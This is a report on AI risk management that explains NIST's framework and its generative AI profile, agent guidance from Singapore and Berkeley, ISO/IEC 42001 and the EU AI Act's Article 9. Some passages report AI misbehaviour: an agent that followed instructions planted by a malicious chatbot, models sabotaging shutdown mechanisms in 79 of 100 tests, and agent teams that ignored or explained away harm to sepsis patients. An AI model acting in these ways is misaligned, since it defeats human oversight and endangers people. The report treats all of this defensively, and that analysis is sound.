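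### Which version is current

Version 1.0 was still the current version in mid-2026 according to NIST's own pages, which contradict reports on several websites that NIST has already published a version 1.1 or 2.0. In June 2026, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* offered version 1.0 for download, with a notice that it "is being revised". In August, the *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST's online copy of the framework's opening pages, had a similar notice. The generative AI profile of July 2024 supplements version 1.0 but does not replace it. Under NIST's numbering, 1.1 would be a minor revision and 2.0 a major one.

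NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove several subjects from the framework, including diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 3, which gives priority to workforce diversity, is therefore likely to change. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a page on an independent website, the agency has announced no date for a draft. NIST may publish one at any time, so an organisation about to write a profile should check the agency's site first. It should look for the old title, because *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's renamed topic page on AI, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

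## Guidance for generative models and AI agents

Testers can compare a résumé score with a recruiter's judgement, but generated text is harder to check because there is rarely one correct output. An agent that can also send emails or pay refunds may do damage before anyone reads what it wrote. NIST's July 2024 profile covers generative AI. Guidance for agents came later, and two of the most detailed frameworks are from a Singapore government agency and a group of researchers at UC Berkeley.

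### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which practitioners call the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, keeps the four functions of the base framework. It adds a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests actions for managing them.

| Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | The system helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
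| Confabulation | It states false things with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It produces threats, incitement or encouragement to self-harm |
| Data privacy | It leaks personal data, or works it out from scattered facts |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running it use a lot of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | It works less well for some groups or languages, or its outputs become too alike |
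| Human-AI configuration | People trust it too much, avoid it needlessly or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | It makes false information cheap to produce and spread |
| Information security | It helps attackers, or attackers manipulate it |
| Intellectual property | It copies protected work or exposes trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | It produces sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent |
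| Value chain and component integration | It contains outside data or models that nobody vetted properly |

NIST places its suggested actions under subcategories of the base framework, so an organisation that already has someone responsible for MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, can give that person the extra tests for generated text. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports more than 200 actions. They mainly cover the four subjects that NIST's public working group discussed: governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before launch and disclosing incidents. NIST planned to add more subcategories, so a subcategory without an action may still need work.

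NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced systems because it wanted evidence for every risk on the list. None of the twelve risks is specifically about systems that act on their own.

### Confabulation, from definition to response

Confabulation includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the conversation. It happens because a language model produces text that statistically resembles its training data, and a probable sentence can be false. NIST considers the problem particularly relevant to long, open-ended answers and specialist subjects.

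One of NIST's examples is a false summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a language model to write 20,000 discharge summaries a year. Under MAP 5.1, the project team considers the consequences of different errors. A wrong admission date is usually a nuisance, but a false statement that the patient has no allergies could be fatal.

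For MEASURE 2.5, clinicians check 400 summaries against the records, one statement at a time. The summaries contain 6,000 statements, and the records do not support 60 of them. The error rate is 1 per cent of statements, but the errors are spread over 52 summaries, so 13 per cent of patients would have something false in their notes. Eight summaries contain a false statement about a drug or an allergy, which would amount to about 400 such summaries a year.

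The hospital responds under MANAGE 1.3 by having an ordinary program copy drugs and allergies directly from the record. The model must link every other statement to a passage in the record. NIST warns that a model may also invent citations and reasoning, which can make readers trust a wrong answer more. Software can check that the passage exists, but a person must judge whether it supports the statement.

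A doctor therefore reviews each summary, although NIST notes that people may defer too much to a system as it becomes more reliable. The hospital can test the reviewers by planting false statements in old summaries. If 10 per cent of new summaries still contain an error and doctors catch 70 per cent of those, they will miss about 600 faulty summaries a year. Before deciding whether this is tolerable, the hospital should check some summaries that doctors wrote themselves, since those contain mistakes too.

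### What changes when a model can act

US bank regulators left AI agents out of their 2026 model guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) covers them in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but that agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps to reach a user's goal. They act through tools, which are programs the model can call, for example to search a database or make a payment.

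An early mistake can affect every later step. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
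| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 20 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, because errors cluster in harder tasks. At one extreme, the agent fails every step of 1 per cent of tasks and completes the other 99 per cent. At the other, no task contains more than one error, so errors affect 20 per cent of tasks and the agent completes 80 per cent. The estimate of 82 per cent is therefore close to the worst case, provided each step is 99 per cent reliable in use.

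An agent may be less reliable in a long task than in testing, because testers often check a step by giving the agent correct inputs, while in a long task it works from its own earlier outputs. An agent that misreads a customer number at step 3 may carry out the next 17 steps flawlessly on the wrong account. Checks can improve reliability. If each step is 99 per cent reliable and a program repairs half of the errors as they occur, reliability rises to 99.5 per cent per step and about 90 per cent over 20 steps.

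Testers need to run whole tasks as well as single steps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for assessing how an agent plans, chooses tools and changes its surroundings over a long series of actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer files and send emails. Neither action looks suspicious by itself, but together they can leak a file.

How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its permissions. Suppose the telephone company lets its chatbot issue refunds of up to $50 each and $2,000 a day. If the payment system enforces those limits, the company cannot lose more than $2,000 a day through refunds, however badly the model behaves. But the model may not follow limits that appear only in its instructions. IMDA therefore prefers access controls to instructions, especially for riskier actions. It also advises organisations to consider whether an agent can change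 data or only read it, and whether they can undo its actions.

Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the model, the platform, the payment tool and the finished agent may each come from a different company. IMDA says the organisation deploying the agent remains accountable for what the agent does, and advises that organisation to set out its suppliers' obligations in contracts. If the contracts leave gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the agent is within its risk tolerance.

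### Singapore's framework and the Berkeley profile

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026, according to its digital ministry (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. In February, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors published their own profile extending NIST's framework to agents, through UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (PPC Land, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026). Neither document is binding.

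| | Singapore | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on action | Minimum access to tools and data, fixed procedures, isolated environments | Minimum access, with more safeguards at higher levels of autonomy |
| Human approval | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | For high-risk or anomalous actions, and after set amounts of unsupervised activity |
| Identity | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent, linked to a person, department or supervising agent | Identifiers that trace an agent's actions, possibly linked to a person or company |
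| Logging | Records that nobody can delete, with priority for high-risk actions | Automatic activity logs, with limits on content and retention |

**Limits on action.** IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In one of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets the maximum total payment and which employee records the agent may use. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

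The Berkeley guidance defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. It recommends emergency shutdown and comprehensive logs for L4 and L5. However, autonomy alone is a poor guide to the possible damage. The OCC notes in its framework for examiners that even a simple rule-based agent can be risky if it can start payments. IMDA avoids this problem by assessing an agent's autonomy separately from the range of actions it can take.

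**Human approval.** Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, sorts IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, and staff audit a sample afterwards. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

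Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the automated group because it can reverse them. That seems too lenient, because cancelling an impostor's access does not recover the files they have already copied.

Reviewing every action is impractical, since 1,000 approvals a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without reading them. It may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so a company needs to plant some errors, as the hospital did, to find out which explanation is right. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no reviewer is available.

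Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises the Berkeley guidance for triggering reviews based on how long an agent has acted unsupervised or how many times it has called other software. An agent may already have made the important decisions by the time it reaches such a threshold. This is a good objection to relying on those triggers alone, but according to PPC Land, the Berkeley guidance also recommends checking an agent's plans before it carries them out and requiring approval for external communications.

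**Identity and shutdown.** The Stanford article also points out that stopping an agent does not stop other agents to which it has delegated work. The Berkeley paper itself cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. IMDA's advice on identity would help. If every agent has its own credentials and a central register links it to its supervisor, a company can find the whole group and cancel its access. It can do this from the payment system or database, without the agents' cooperation.

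**Logging.** IMDA wants organisations to keep records that let investigators reconstruct failures. The Berkeley paper warns that comprehensive logs can become a form of surveillance. It recommends recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and setting a maximum retention period. A company can follow both by keeping logs that no one can alter and deleting them on a fixed date, unless an investigation needs them for longer.

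### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent without having access to it, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model is likely to read. NIST described this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in the 2024 profile. The instructions might lead a chatbot to give a false answer, but an agent might act on them.

Google and three Singapore government agencies tested an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent's job was to test other companies' chatbots for safety, so the researchers built a malicious chatbot that told the agent to visit other websites. In some runs, it did. As one remedy, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests limiting the agent to a list of permitted websites, which would block other sites even if the agent tried to follow the instruction.

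In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce them, with comments due by 18 December. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. Companies can already use the draft to check their lists of threats for gaps, though it does not add requirements to the AI Risk Management Framework.

### Why teams of agents check less

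The IMDA and Berkeley guidance documents both advise companies to test agents together as well as individually. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares a single agent with a team of nine on the same tasks. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and each treatment cost $4,000. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost $108,000 and exceed the $100,000 budget, so the agents had to give up one of the goals.

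Teams of agents were more likely than single agents to sacrifice safety. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

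The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part, and teams ran the complete program on patient data less often, so they noticed fewer of the missed cases. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Keeping to an assigned task is usually desirable, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

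Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers accounted for whether the agents had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points. This is good evidence that those behaviours explain most of the gap, but not proof, because the researchers did not assign them at random. Another limitation is that the transcripts were classified by another Claude model, which had access to each run's outcome. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

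The researchers then tried several remedies:

| Measure | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| Group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis task with two models, but unreliable overall |
| Agents review each other's work | Unreliable, even with instructions to look for safety problems |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
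| One programmer is safety lead and may change any file | Helped with several models, but not consistently |
| Safety lead and written specification together | The most reliable, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender |

Srinivasan and colleagues found that making every agent responsible for safety worked less well than giving one agent responsibility and authority over the whole program. IMDA's sample controls for groups of agents mostly limit what the agents share with each other, so adding an agent with this role would be useful. However, the study covered only Claude models on tasks with conflicting goals, and other teams of agents may behave differently.

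The safety lead can change any file, which also conflicts with the advice to give each agent as little access as possible. With that access, it can do more damage if it makes a mistake or obeys a hidden instruction. A lead that could only block the finished program would be less dangerous, but the researchers did not test whether it would work as well.

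## The ISO/IEC 42001 management system standard

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, sets definite requirements for an AI management system, and an outside auditor can check whether an organisation meets them. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply for a certificate. By contrast, nobody certifies that a company follows the NIST framework, and the company can choose which of the 72 subcategories to carry out. ISO published the standard in December 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, although Europe is also writing separate standards for its AI Act.

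### Outcomes and management systems

The outcome described in NIST's MEASURE 2.11 is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A management system standard mainly covers the arrangements that keep such work going. It requires managers to set objectives and provide money and skilled staff, and someone to check whether people did the work and correct the problem if they didn't.

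The two kinds of document overlap but are not interchangeable. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk matches MEASURE 2.11 only to guidance on assessing a system's impact on people and society. A firm could follow that guidance without comparing error rates between groups.

Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's method as plan, do, check and act, applied across an organisation rather than to the details of each AI application. The standard's clauses have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO's quality and information security standards, so a firm already certified to either can extend its existing audits and reviews to cover AI.

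Suppose a shop with 20 employees sells electric bicycles online and buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions. It might apply the clauses like this:

| Stage | Clause | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4. Context | Records that it uses AI but does not develop it, which laws apply, what customers expect and which activities the system covers |
| Plan | 5. Leadership | The owner approves an AI policy and gives the customer service manager responsibility for the system |
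| Plan | 6. Planning | Assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls and sets objectives |
| Plan | 7. Support | Pays for training and keeps the documents up to date |
| Do | 8. Operation | Runs the chatbot with the chosen controls and repeats the assessments |
| Check | 9. Evaluation | Measures the results, carries out an internal audit and reports to the owner |
| Act | 10. Improvement | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

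The last clause requires corrective action, which ISO/IEC defines as eliminating the cause of a mistake and preventing a recurrence. If the chatbot quotes an old deadline for returns, the shop has to correct the page it read and also find out why the page was out of date. Perhaps the person who used to update it left in March and nobody took over the job.

### How a risk leads to a control

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a test, a contract term or a piece of software. The shop's chatbot answers 30,000 questions a year, including 1,200 about batteries and chargers, and the wrong charger could start a fire. The shop deals with this risk in six steps:

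1. It sets its risk criteria. The owner will accept no more than two wrong charger recommendations a year.
2. It assesses the consequences and likelihood. Staff put 200 past charger questions to the chatbot and find four wrong answers. That is 2 per cent, or 24 a year.
3. It compares the result with the criteria and ranks the risk. Twenty-four is far above the limit, so chargers come first.
4. It chooses a treatment and works out which controls it needs. Ordinary software will intercept charger questions and look up the answer in a table. In trials it recognises 95 per cent of them, which leaves 60 a year for the model. At a 2 per cent error rate, the model would get about one wrong.
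5. It compares its controls with the list in Annex A of the standard, in case it has forgotten any.
6. It writes a statement of applicability and a treatment plan. The responsible manager then has to approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

The shop should do a larger test before anyone accepts that risk. With four errors in 200 questions, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Even at 0.5 per cent, the model would give six wrong answers a year without the new software, so the shop was right to act. But at 5 per cent, the model would still get three of the remaining 60 questions wrong, which is over the limit. The questions that the software fails to recognise may also be unusually hard for the model.

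ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, but lets the organisation choose the method. It refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk that follows ISO 31000 clause by clause. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of that guide, adds nothing to ISO 31000 on three of the eight principles of risk management, but some of its additions elsewhere would be useful to the shop. It recommends an inventory of everywhere the organisation develops or uses AI, which might reveal that the accounts clerk has been using a second chatbot to answer suppliers. It also suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces, and warns that staff may lose expertise as they come to rely on AI, so if the shop's mechanics stop answering charger questions, eventually nobody may notice an error in the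 table.

### The statement of applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups. Konfirmity, a compliance vendor, lists the groups as policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use and third parties. A firm doesn't have to adopt them all. It has to write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and left out. It can also add controls of its own. Part of the shop's statement might read:

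| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Include | Wrong advice about chargers could cause a fire |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Include | Customers may notice errors before staff do |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Include | The supplier can change the model between tests |
| A.6.1.2 Objectives for responsible development | Leave out | The shop does not develop AI |
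| A.7.4 Quality of data | Leave out | The shop does not train the model |
| Charger table (the shop's own) | Include | It keeps most charger questions away from the model |

The shop left out data quality because it does not train the model. This is a bad reason, since the chatbot reads the shop's catalogue and an outdated entry could lead to a wrong answer. A colleague or an auditor can spot the mistake because the shop had to write its reason down. A plain list of adopted controls would not have revealed it.

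The statement can't make up for a poor risk assessment. A shop that never considered chargers would have no control for them, and its statement could still look complete. Comparing the shop's controls with Annex A might not reveal the omission, because Annex A has to suit every kind of organisation and doesn't mention bicycle chargers.

The paperwork is also considerable for 20 people. Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents*, a vendor's guide, says a firm must document every control it includes, though one document can cover several. This gives a small firm a reason to leave controls out, so it matters how well the firm justifies each exclusion.

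### Risk to the firm and impact on people

A risk that costs the firm little may be disastrous for somebody else. Suppose one in 500 wrong charger recommendations leads to a fire. With 24 wrong recommendations a year, the shop could expect a fire about once every 20 years. If its insurance covers everything above the first $5,000, fires cost the shop an average of about $240 a year. The chatbot also misstates the return deadline 300 times a year, at $10 a time, for a total of $3,000. If the shop considered only these costs, it would fix the return deadline errors first.

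ISO/IEC tries to prevent this in two ways. The risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. The organisation must also have a process for a separate AI system impact assessment, which covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The shop can use the results when it judges the consequences of each risk.

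ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is the guide to impact assessment. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who approves it, when to review it, and how to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. Assessors describe the system and its data, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and ways it might fail. They also record where people will use it and in which languages. Recording the languages would help the shop notice a gap in its testing if a fifth of its customers wrote in Polish but all 200 of its test questions were in English.

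An impact assessment makes it harder for the shop to overlook the customer whose house might burn down, but the shop still sets its own risk limits, as it would under the NIST framework.

### What an auditor examines

An auditor compares the shop's documents with the standard, then looks for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. Advisera lists some of the records involved, including internal audit reports, management review minutes and corrective action forms.

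Suppose the shop has promised to test every new version of the chatbot on 200 charger questions. The auditor finds that the supplier released three new versions last year, but the shop has only two sets of results. This is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, even if the untested version never gave a wrong answer. Another shop could pass with a worse chatbot if it had all three sets of results, each showing a 4 per cent error rate, and a signed decision that this rate is within its limit.

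A certificate is evidence that an organisation runs the required process, but does not prove that any particular model is safe. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The supplier might replace the model a dozen times in that period.

The rules for certifiers are meant to prevent misleading claims. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The shop may advertise its certified management system, but it can't put a certification mark on the chatbot on that basis. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the certifier relied on. A careful customer would ask for that statement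 and for the scope of the certificate, because a large company can certify one division and leave out the one whose product the customer is buying.

ISO/IEC 42006 also addresses the auditors' competence and independence:

- Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI.
- A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name.
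- Clients can withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then has to decide whether it can audit the system adequately without it. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

These rules appeared about a year and a half after the standard, so the first certifiers relied on more general ones. Experienced AI auditors are also scarce. For up to two years after 2025, team leaders can substitute experience of information security audits for some of the AI audit experience they need. A leader who qualifies this way may know how to check access controls but not how to judge whether 200 test questions are enough. The rules partly compensate by requiring the team as a whole to understand machine learning and the client's business.

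The client normally pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a financial reason to keep the client. Banning certifiers from consulting removes one conflict of interest but not this one.

### Whether earlier certificates made workplaces safer

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence of its effects. Certificates last three years, so a firm certified in the month the standard was published would only now be due to renew. OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard that preceded ISO 45001, offers an older comparison. It also certified a management system rather than a result, and researchers could compare certification with injury records.

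*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) is an event study of 211 US-listed manufacturers with certificates. It compared each firm's performance around certification with the performance expected without it, and found significant improvements in safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability. The gains were larger when operations were more complex and when their parts depended more closely on one another. This makes sense, since a formal process should help most where one person cannot keep track of everything.

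Heras-Saizarbitoria et al. (2019) observed that very few studies had examined the standard's effect on accident or injury rates. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) addressed this gap. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, combined data from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to BSI, a company that sells certification, the research covered roughly 300 certified establishments and "conclusively" proved that such a standard benefits an organisation.

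That claim is too strong for a comparison of companies that chose whether to apply. The companies that applied may have been more careful from the start, as may volunteers for the NIST framework. If so, a certificate would still help a buyer find a safe supplier, but a government that required every factory to get one should not expect injuries to fall.

Six companies in Iran had less encouraging results. Only one of the three that obtained OHSAS 18001 certification improved its safety record afterwards, and across 66 company-years of data, injuries were not measurably lower in the certified years. With so few companies, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

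The manufacturing results suggest that regular audits and clear responsibilities can help, but they apply only partly to AI. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, and the employer can count it. A customer who receives bad advice about a charger may never learn that it was wrong, so the shop's internal audit could miss the failure. A chatbot can also change faster than factory hazards do, because its supplier can replace the model overnight, so a yearly audit that would catch a missing machine guard may come too late to catch a bad update.

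## The risk management duty in the EU AI Act

Following ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for providers of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators postponed the duty in 2026, and it will start to apply in December 2027.

### What counts as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, text, an image, a recommendation or a decision. It may keep learning after release but does not have to. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A telephone company's program that adds a late fee after 14 days is therefore outside the Act.

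The Act's definition of AI roughly, but not exactly, separates learned systems from deterministic software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include systems that reason from facts and rules written by experts, so an early expert system for medical diagnosis counts as AI even though it learned nothing from data. A chess program that searches possible moves with a fixed scoring formula does not count, and neither does a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

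Logistic regression, which banks have long used to score borrowers, is the most disputed case. It multiplies each fact about an applicant by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. A computer finds the coefficients by fitting them to past loans. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the grounds that these systems do not go beyond "basic data processing".

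That sentence could exclude logistic regression itself or only software that makes such methods faster. The examples that follow it, such as machine learning that speeds up a physics simulation, fit the second reading better. The guidelines also describe basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, whereas a regression learns its coefficients from data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is within the Act. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* also finds the guidelines inconsistent with recital 12.

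A good deal of money depends on the answer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025), a legal blog post, notes that the exclusion could free many credit and insurance systems from the high-risk duties. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, says it helped persuade the Commission to take a narrower view, but considers the point still open. It argues that these models are deterministic, easy to interpret and fixed after release. Those properties should make them easier to control, but a formula with eight coefficients can still turn people down unfairly. The critics also have the better argument on the wording, so a lender that relies on the exclusion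 takes a legal risk.

### Duties that depend on the use

Most AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, according to the European Commission. The Act bans a few practices, requires some systems to be transparent to the public, and keeps its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

A system can be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. The same language model could therefore be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank applicants but not when the employer uses it to write the job advertisement.

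A provider can avoid the high-risk duties for a listed use if the system meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document its assessment that the system qualifies before release, and register the system. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* reports that the Commission published draft guidance in May 2026 with examples of how to classify systems, and took comments until 23 June.

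### Article 9 step by step

Suppose a company sells software that watches students through their webcams during remote exams and flags possible cheating. University staff then watch the recording and decide what to do. Monitoring students for cheating is a listed use, so the company, as the provider, has to comply with Article 9. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out a continuous process with four steps:

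1. The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The software might flag a student who keeps looking away because of a tic.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A busy university might fail every flagged student without watching the recordings.
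3. It evaluates other risks that emerge from data collected after release. Complaints might reveal that the software flags students who read questions aloud to themselves.
4. It adopts measures to deal with the risks.

These steps cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider can do little, for example, if a university expels students for minor offences. The text is inconsistent about whether the provider must address risks from misuse. The fourth step refers only to the risks found in the first, which come from intended use, but a later paragraph calls for reducing the risks identified and evaluated in the whole process. A provider would therefore be unwise to assume that it can leave the risks of misuse unaddressed.

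Article 9 ranks the measures much as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The exam company, for example, might stop treating eye movements as evidence of cheating. For risks that cannot be eliminated, the provider must add controls where appropriate, such as refusing to record a result until a staff member has watched the flagged clip. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, but a warning in the manual is not enough if the provider could have corrected the design.

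The design rule mentions technical feasibility but not cost. Read literally, it could require an expensive change that prevents very little harm. Other paragraphs soften this by referring to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate and to an "appropriate balance" between measures. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* favours matching safeguards such as human oversight and cybersecurity to the risk in each scenario. Most providers will probably read the rule this way, though no court has yet had to decide the question.

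After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice the provider will usually decide first, because biometric systems are the only kind of listed use for which outside assessment is currently planned. A company applying the NIST framework also sets its own risk tolerance, but under the Act a public authority can later examine the decision and disagree with it.

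Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The exam company would have to do this before selling to schools. Companies that already manage risk under another EU law can combine the two processes.

### What a probabilistic threshold could look like

Providers have to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 9 gives no numbers. The exam company might set three limits, each of which the whole 95 per cent confidence interval has to meet:

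| Measure | Threshold set beforehand | Test result | 95 per cent interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest students flagged | Below 1% | 24 of 4,000 (0.6%) | 0.4 to 0.9% | Pass |
| Staged cheating detected | Above 60% | 150 of 200 (75%) | 69 to 80% | Pass |
| Honest students with a tic or tremor flagged | Below 2% | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 0.6 to 3.2% | Fail |

The software fails the third test even though its observed rate of 1.5 per cent is below the limit, because 400 exams are too few to rule out a rate of 3 per cent. If the rate stayed at 1.5 per cent, the company would need roughly 3,000 exams by such students to pass, and improving the software may be easier than finding that many. The company cannot raise the limit to 4 per cent, because Article 9 requires it to define thresholds before the test.

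To run the third test, the company needs to know which students have a tic or tremor. This is health data, which has special protection in EU law. The 2026 amendment lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

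Staff also can't tell much from a pass about how far to trust a flag. Suppose students take 100,000 exams a year with this software and cheat in 2,000 of them. At the tested rates, the software would flag about 1,500 cheats and 590 honest students, so more than a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent. Staff who took the 0.6 per cent false alarm rate to mean that flags are nearly always right would make serious mistakes. The company should therefore give universities both the false alarm rate and the expected share of flagged students who are innocent, and explain that this share depends on how common cheating is.

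Article 9 would have allowed the company to choose 5 per cent as its first limit, provided it could defend that limit as appropriate to the purpose. At that rate, the software could flag up to 4,900 honest students a year.

### The draft standard prEN 18228

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard to fill in the details of Article 9. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished text in its Official Journal, the text will become a harmonised standard, and providers who follow it will be presumed to comply. Providers may use another method but would then have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

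CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its approach from product safety. It uses the usual definition of risk and covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people in one of these ways. Separate clauses cover the criteria for each residual risk, the criteria for the overall residual risk, testing, the order of measures, and the information to collect after release.

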